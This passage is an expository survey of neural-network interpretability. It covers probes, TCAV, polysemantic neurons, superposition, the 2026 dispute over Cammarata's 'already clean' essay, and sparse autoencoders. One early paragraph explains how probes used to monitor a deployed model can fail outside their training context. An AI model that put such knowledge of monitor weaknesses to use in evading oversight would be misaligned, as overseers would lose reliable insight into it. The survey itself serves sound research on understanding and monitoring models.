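- A neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. In a larger sample, paper titles explained fewer than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.
- Several neurons identified compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly in the test data, but a broader collection of text showed that they also responded to many unrelated phrases.

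Researchers find many of these errors only when they use a probe outside the context it was trained in. On short texts, for example, probes that read the average over all words did better in most layers than probes that read the last word. On the stories, the probes that read the average failed to detect ambition, because two relevant sentences made little difference among dozens of irrelevant ones. Choosing a monitor by its test accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. Probes also tend to work better in new contexts when the concept has a higher abstraction score.

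The last-word probes passed the test with the stories, which is encouraging. But the same language model generated both the stories and the training examples, so they may share patterns that human writing lacks. Anyone using a probe to monitor a deployed model would also want to know how often it gives false alarms on ordinary conversations.

### Measuring whether a concept affects the answer

A probe can also be accurate when the network doesn't use the information. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method to measure whether a concept influences a network's answer. To find out how much stripes influence a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher trains a linear classifier to distinguish photographs of striped things from random photographs, using the activations in one layer.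 The classifier gives the direction for "striped" in that layer, which is the concept activation vector, v. For each photograph of a zebra, the researcher then calculates whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the activation moved a tiny step along v.

The result of this calculation is a directional derivative. If f(x) is the layer's activation for photograph x and h is the score for "zebra", it is

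S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the score changes with each neuron. In a layer of two neurons, the gradient for one photograph might be (2, −1) and v might be (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this happens:

TCAV score = photographs with S(x) > 0 / all photographs of the class

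If the derivative is positive for 164 of 200 photographs of zebras, the score is 164 / 200 = 0.82. The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so 164 tiny effects give the same result as 164 large ones. A score of 0.82 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 82% of the decision.

Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" at first seemed important for zebras, but it failed this test.

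They found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras in two widely used image classifiers, as expected. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had no labels for gender. "Arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried, and 30 pictures per concept were enough to show this.

Such scores are hard to verify, so Kim and colleagues also built a test case in which they could check them. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network might learn to use the object, the caption or both. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched the results for cabs and cucumbers. By contrast, when 50 people looked at saliency maps of the same networks and judged whether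 the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

TCAV helped explain why a network that graded eye damage from diabetes often graded mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious damage. The doctor who advised the project said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

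TCAV comes closer than a plain probe to showing that the network uses a concept, but it has the same problem with correlated properties. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits. The derivative also measures the effect of only a tiny change to the activation, so ablation is a stronger test.

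### Räz's objection

Räz's objection that examples do not settle what a concept means applies to both network dissection and TCAV. A set of images showing zebras, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings may be meant to represent "striped", but the images also fit "high contrast" and "parallel edges".

Network dissection can also only choose concepts from a fixed list. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, relates this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument: the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one is missing. A person could instead look at the active regions and name the concept freely, but the same region can have several descriptions. In Räz's example, a part of an image that shows a plane also shows a tube with wings. He traces this difficulty to W. V. O. Quine's work on the indeterminacy of reference. Räz thinks TCAV does somewhat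 better because users can choose any examples they like, but it still tests only for information along a straight direction.

Something like the plane example occurred in the 2017 dissection study, where a neuron in one of the networks responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. That case also suggests a partial answer to Räz, since researchers can show the network an egg to distinguish "plane" from "white ellipsoid". Quine's problem also arises between people, yet they usually understand each other. Contrasting examples can rule out the alternatives that researchers think of, but no finite set of examples rules out all the others.

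Räz still thinks the methods provide evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts, such as the one between airplanes and hangars, and he proposes two ways to make them more reliable. One is to look for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. Researchers could combine TCAV with feature visualization, in which a program generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if they were independent. Kim and colleagues had already generated images from their vectors for corgis and knitted fabric, and thought they looked right. But the vectors came from the same photographs as the TCAV scores, so an error in the choice of photographs would affect both the images and the scores.

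He also proposes using synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts as well as for the final classes. In a dataset of artificial animals, every paw, ear and patch of fur would have a label, and researchers could check whether a method finds these concepts in a network that was trained only to name the animals. The experiment with the captions did this on a small scale, with two concepts to tell apart. Räz considers it a major challenge to find a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts. Researchers would also have to decide in advance which ones to label, so they could still misunderstand a network that relied on something they had not thought of.

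## What single neurons respond to

Researchers can pick a neuron and try to work out what activates it, instead of starting from a list of named concepts. Much of this research concerns whether a typical neuron has one meaning or several unrelated ones, a question that set off a public dispute in October 2026.

### How researchers study a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images or texts through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty photographs all show dogs' snouts, "dog snout" is a reasonable first guess. But the neuron may be responding to something else the photographs share, such as fur. It may also respond more weakly to things that never reach the top twenty.

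Synthetic images help with the first problem. A program starts with random noise and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats this until a pattern such as an eye or a wheel appears. Since the program adds only what raises the activation, it should leave out things that merely tend to appear in the same photographs. But without constraints, the result is often fine noise that means nothing to people, so researchers make the program favour smoother pictures, and the images partly reflect their choices. The method is also harder to use on text, because a program cannot change a word slightly.

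It would take people far too long to study every neuron in a language model by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, describes an attempt to automate the work for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received pieces of text, with the neuron's activation for each word or part of a word, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
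2. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text.
3. A program compared the predictions with the real activations and calculated a score, with 1 for a perfect match.

Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, but people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is bad, but it can also mean that no short explanation exists or that the neuron represents something people have no word for. OpenAI lists the last two possibilities among the method's limitations.

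### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described one in a later layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014. The neuron, numbered 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers concluded that these had no subtle feature in common, because images synthesized to activate the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

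Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Researchers at Anthropic found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make a network harder to inspect or repair. A researcher cannot tell from high activation in neuron 4e:55 whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and setting the neuron to zero may affect the recognition of both.

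In 2021, Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported what they called multimodal neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. One of them responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". These images have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels, but people easily see the connection. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar neuron in a patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

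Multimodal neurons are among the clearest examples of single neurons that respond to a concept rather than to a visual pattern. Even so, it is hard to count how many meanings such a neuron has. One responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, and a strict observer could count those as two meanings and call the neuron polysemantic.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely.

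The input to their simplest network is a list of numbers, x, each of which stands for one made-up feature. A feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller hidden layer, h, then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weights W assign each feature a direction in the hidden layer. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes the dot product of the hidden vector h with that feature's direction, adds a constant from b and sets negative results to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x′, counting errors more heavily for features the researchers marked as important.

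With five features and a hidden layer of two numbers, the network kept more features as sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature was absent, increased. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

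The directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each arrow has length 1, the two hidden neurons have these values when one feature is fully present:

| Feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first neuron changes with all five features and the second with four, so both are polysemantic. Even so, the network can tell the features apart. Suppose only A is present. Multiplying the hidden layer by each of the five directions gives

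A: 1.00, B: 0.31, C: −0.81, D: −0.81, E: 0.31

The overlap between neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, so B and E seem faintly present. The network can correct this by setting b to −0.31. B and E then fall to zero, the ReLU removes C and D, and A keeps a value of 0.69, which larger weights can restore to 1.

The trick fails when certain features occur together. If A and C are both fully present, they partly cancel each other, and each ends up with 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19. B lies between them and gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After 0.31 is subtracted from each, only B remains, although B is absent from the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, gives the example of a network that receives "dog" and "heart" together and may treat them as "apple".

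Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs, and a network that kept all five would constantly make mistakes. If each is present 10% of the time, this happens in only 8% of inputs, so it is worth keeping all five and accepting an occasional error. The ReLU is also essential. Without it, the network cannot remove the small overlaps and keeps only the two most important features.

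Layers in real networks are much larger than those in the toy models. Random directions in a large layer are almost at right angles, so a network could represent many more features than it has neurons, with little overlap between them. Any given sentence also involves only a few of the things a language model might represent. Superposition therefore seemed plausible in large networks, and researchers trained sparse autoencoders to recover the overlapping features. But the toy models show only that superposition can help a network under certain conditions. Researchers chose the features in those models, and nobody has a list of the features in a real network.

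Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence of superposition than they may seem. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have one without the other. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent "red" as (1, 1) and "round" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only two features and their directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition. Bau and colleagues' random rotation of a layer had a similar effect, because it mixed the neurons without adding any features.

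### Cammarata's rival account

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, has since changed his mind about the neuron he helped make famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay published on 15 October, he proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its main examples of superposition.

In his view, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because it is easy to invent a description that fits any two things after the fact. The V shape also predicts how the neuron responds to objects that nobody had in mind when they first described the neuron. It less obviously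 fits cat legs, which the 2020 description included.

*New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is a V shape. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron detects any V shape. By this account, Cammarata accepts the original observation and disputes only that the combination was arbitrary.

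Cammarata attributes most other polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and branches into related ones as training continues. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixes unrelated things. He traces the idea to a little-noticed subsection of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons.

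The two accounts differ on why items share a neuron. In superposition, a network puts unrelated features together because they rarely occur together in the input, so the combination reveals almost nothing. In recursive generalization, the items are related in how the network represents them, and a researcher can hope to find the connection. Cammarata's essay gives another example, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained words with "pr".

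Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He added later improvements in network design, without changing the size or training data, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He says the neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused unrelated features to share neurons, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons.

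This experiment is a real problem for superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, if other people also find the neurons easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which handle a much wider range of subjects than an image classifier.

Cammarata also withdraws a second example from 2020, in which the network seemed to store a car feature across several neurons that respond to dogs, for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

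### What the 2026 audits counted

The essay's most widely repeated figures come from preliminary audits of language models. In Qwen3-32B, a public model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two sums, and the result can be strongly positive for some texts and strongly negative for others. The audit evaluates these two ends of the neuron's range, called poles, separately. If a neuron responded to French at one pole and to cooking at the other, it would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron as a whole has two.

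Hindustan Times reports another audit, this one of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had studied in 2023. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and found that about 70% had one main meaning. The OpenAI project had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

| Network | Year of audit | What researchers judged | Criterion | Result |
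|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons | OpenAI's most generous measure of interpretability | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | Roughly 90% |

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% in the last column are not directly comparable. The weights of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% cannot come from a change in its neurons. Some of it must come from better tools. An unknown part comes from the change in criterion, since "has one main meaning" is easier to satisfy than a score for predicting activations. The choice of measure had a large effect even within the 2023 project, where a score of 0.8 would have given 0.3% instead of 1.7%. The 70% and 90% figures come from audits of different models, one counting neurons and the other counting poles.

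Sampling error is a minor issue by comparison. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of only about four percentage points either way.

Cammarata says the exact figure depends on where one sets the thresholds. One choice is how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. His Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so a low threshold makes it look less specific. Another choice is what counts as one thing, such as whether an idiom and its equivalent in another language are one job or two. The tools can also mislead. One that looked only at the preceding text found "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

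Cammarata included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough pointer.

### Replies and tests

Some early reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability specialists were generally less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an MIT Technology Review article (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

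Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This objection is hard to settle by looking at more neurons, because both sides could agree on which inputs activate a neuron and still disagree about whether those inputs share a single meaning.

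Nanda also doubts that explaining individual neurons is enough to explain the network. *Hindustan Times* illustrates his worry with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the problem is real. In the earlier word example, neither neuron represented "male", but a weighted sum of the two did. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and he does not claim a full solution.

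Superposition could also persist between the layers of a language model even if every neuron had only one meaning. The layers of GPT-2 XL pass information through a shared list of 1,600 numbers for each word or part of a word, and each of the model's 307,200 neurons adds to that list in its own direction. At most 1,600 directions can all be at right angles to each other in that space, so some of the neurons' contributions must overlap. Neurons with one meaning would make it easier to see what is added to the list, but later layers would still have to separate the overlapping contributions.

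Goodfire released a technical companion to the essay on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. They divide the inputs that activate a neuron into "modes" according to the smaller circuits that produce the activation. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The circuits give a reason to treat two uses of a neuron as one or as separate, so deciding what a neuron means depends less on a reader's intuition. They also test their descriptions in several ways, including by generating new inputs for the neuron.

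"Sparse" here means that only a small share of the neurons matters for any one prediction. To test this, Tigges and colleagues kept the most active neurons in each layer, set the others to zero and measured how much the prediction error rose. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few groups at a time. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts (7.8%), the error rose by only 2.9%. They did not change a further expert that is always active.

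On 28 November, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) published an independent check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 public models had to keep. The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families of models without experts. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has many more neurons in total, so it still needed about twenty times as many for each prediction as the smallest.

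The falling share of active neurons supports the claim that neurons in larger models are more selective. But the number of active neurons grows, and someone who wants to explain a particular answer has to deal with that number. The check covers only sparsity, and a model could use few neurons at a time even if each had several unrelated meanings. Neither the essay nor the blog post has been peer-reviewed.

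### Freiesleben's case against single units

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben had questioned the focus on single neurons before this dispute, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He examines the common view in machine learning that networks must develop abstract human concepts to perform complex tasks, and the further claim by some researchers that individual units store these concepts. He agrees that networks can perform complex prediction tasks and allows that they may learn both human and non-human concepts to do so, but he concludes that the evidence is against single units storing human concepts.

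Cammarata's findings contradict this less than they seem to. If he is right about 4e:55, the neuron has a coherent meaning, but not "cat" or "car". Another of his neurons, which thezvi quotes, responds to a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. People can understand that description, though probably no language has a word for it. People could therefore be able to describe nearly every neuron in a network even if the network stored few ordinary human concepts in single neurons.

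The multimodal neurons are harder to fit with Freiesleben's view, since "spider" is an ordinary concept. But a neuron that responds to a concept may not be the only place where the network represents it. For example, the largest Pythia model predicted French almost as well without one of Gurnee and colleagues' French neurons.

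## Finding features without a list of concepts

Studies of single neurons can miss a concept that a network spreads over many neurons, and probes find only concepts that somebody has already named. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to overcome both limits. They learn a dictionary of directions from the network's activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each feature in the dictionary has its own direction, and there are usually many more features than the layer has neurons. Training repeats four steps:

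1. The encoder calculates how active each feature is. For feature i, it multiplies the activation x by a list of weights wᵢ, adds a constant and sets negative totals to zero: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results, plus a constant: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. A program calculates the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active features: loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).
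4. The program changes the encoder's weights, the directions and the constants slightly to reduce the loss.

The directions here have length 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The network under study does not change.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1). Then the activation is 1.25 of each:

1.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.25 + 0.75, 1.00) = (2, 1)

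The dot product of the activation with each direction is 2 for both features, which is too high because the directions overlap. The encoder therefore uses its own weights, (1, −0.75) for the first feature and (0, 1.25) for the second, which give 1.25 for both. The first feature's weights also give zero when only the second feature is present.

The penalty matters because a large dictionary can usually produce the same activation in many ways. Suppose the dictionary gains a third direction, (0.89, 0.45), which points straight at (2, 1). About 2.24 of this feature alone reproduces the activation. The penalty then applies to 2.24 instead of 2.5, so the loss is lower. If the first two features stood for "red" and "square", the third would stand for red squares. The dictionary may therefore learn a separate feature for a common combination, even if the network handles the two properties separately.

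A newer design, the TopK autoencoder, keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a very small language model at Anthropic. They had first tried to get neurons with one meaning each by training models in which very few neurons are active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose four equally common contexts are each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only the first context, the model has to guess among three words in all other cases, and its average error is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron detects the first two contexts together, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2 = 0.69. Training reduces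 the error, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

They therefore left the model unchanged and trained dictionaries on 8 billion of its activations. The model had a single layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. The researchers mainly studied a dictionary with 4,096 features.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. This script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No neuron does anything similar, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

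Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated how easy 162 features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which were which. He judged strong and weak activations separately, because many neurons seem to have one meaning until one looks at their weaker activations. The median score for features was 12, and any score above 8 meant fairly easy to interpret. The median for neurons was 0, which meant he could not even guess at a meaning. Anthropic's language model Claude also wrote descriptions of features and neurons and used them to predict which tokens each one makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

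The researchers also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions to measure how much the reconstructions missed. The model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the layer, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained three dictionaries on the information that passes between layers halfway through the model. Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

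| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | About 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | About 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature was the most active on average. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

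Another feature responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it did respond to division by zero and invalid inputs to a function. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. A third feature responded to the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that only called another one to do the adding.

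Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features, using a scale from 0 to 3 for how well each passage fitted the feature's proposed meaning. Passages that activated a feature strongly fitted well, but weak activations were less specific, and for the Golden Gate Bridge feature they included other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, but randomly chosen features also scored better than randomly chosen neurons.

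Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. The researchers also examined 50 neurons by hand and found that they typically responded to several unrelated things. Cammarata disputes this kind of judgment.

### Describing features in words

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers leave most of this work to language models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods, many of which extend the procedure that OpenAI used for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The language model can describe a feature in any words, so researchers do not need a fixed list of concepts. But the description depends on which passages the model receives, and it may change if researchers use a different prompt or model. The descriptions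 also tend to be too general.

Feldhus and Kopf sort the ways of scoring a description into five groups:

- **Simulation.** A second language model uses the description to predict the feature's activations. In an easier version called detection, it only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether these are the ones that activate the feature.
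- **Tests on inputs.** Researchers compare the feature's activations on passages that fit the description with its activations on others.
- **Tests on outputs.** Researchers change the feature's activity and check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.
- **Similarity of meaning.** If the right answer is known, a program measures how close the description is to it.
- **Human judgment.** People rate whether the description is accurate, clear or useful.

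A description can fit most of the passages that activate a feature even when most passages that fit the description don't activate it. Suppose a feature is active in 100 passages, 90 of which mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but the collection contains 300 passages that mention the bridge. The description "Golden Gate Bridge" fits 90% of the activating passages, but only 30% of the passages that fit it activate the feature. The ratings by Claude 3 Opus measured only how well a description fit the activating passages. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring how often passages that fit a description activate the feature, partly because it is hard to generate a fair sample of text about a concept.

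A high simulation score may also reflect how good the second language model is at guessing. Feldhus and Kopf consider tests on outputs the most rigorous, but most automatic scores still measure only correlation. Mechanistic researchers use human ratings less often than researchers in related areas of language processing.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Text has structure of its own, so a feature may reflect a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the text alone would have.

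Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the usual scores would reveal this difference in larger models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained dictionaries on several versions of each:

- the normal, trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- models in which random numbers, with the same average and spread, replaced the trained weights;
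- as a control, the trained model with new random numbers in place of every token it received.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary and then took the fuzzing test. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The dictionaries for the trained and random versions also often reconstructed the activations about equally well. But in the smallest models, the trained version scored better than the random ones, which fits the earlier result from the one-layer model.

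The control suggests that the high scores arise because a random network still starts with the same list of numbers every time it receives a given token, such as "file". An autoencoder can learn to pick out the resulting pattern. In the control, the numbers are new each time, so there is no such pattern to find. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may preserve or even increase the sparse structure that language already has.

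But the features of the random networks were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature, which is 0 bits if the feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while features in the random versions did not become more complex in later layers. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

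Heap and colleagues accept that some features clearly come from what a model has learned, but they object to the scores because a high average would not show whether a dictionary contains such features. They recommend routinely repeating every test on a random network. A description such as "the token 'file'" deserves much more suspicion than "errors in code", because it is hard to see how a random network could group a misspelled variable with a division by zero.

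### Dictionaries from different seeds

An autoencoder's initial weights are random and depend on a number called the seed. If the features it finds already exist in the network, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varying only the seed.

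Two dictionaries can contain the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them. An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is generous, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but two random directions in a large layer would almost never be that close.

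Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training increased the overlap.

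The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many made sense. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in the detection test. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Each dictionary therefore misses some features that people could understand.

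The design of the autoencoder explains part of the problem. Older autoencoders, which use a ReLU and a penalty, were more stable than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common.

A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), reports a higher figure. The team trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30%, because the models differ and the team compared only the directions. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

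The unstable features mattered less to the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing them still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. The unstable features also tended to respond to details of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

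Gerasimov and colleagues think that the unstable features are often different descriptions of the same part of the activation space, just as two people can describe positions on the same map, one by distance north and east, the other by distance north-east and north-west. The unstable features of one dictionary together covered much the same region as those of another. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since the region took up roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions. But a classifier that learned to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another, which suggests that the region is real.

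As a remedy, they pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the remaining features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, which may not suit some concepts. For instance, a network could place the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. No single direction can describe the circle, because it lies in a plane.

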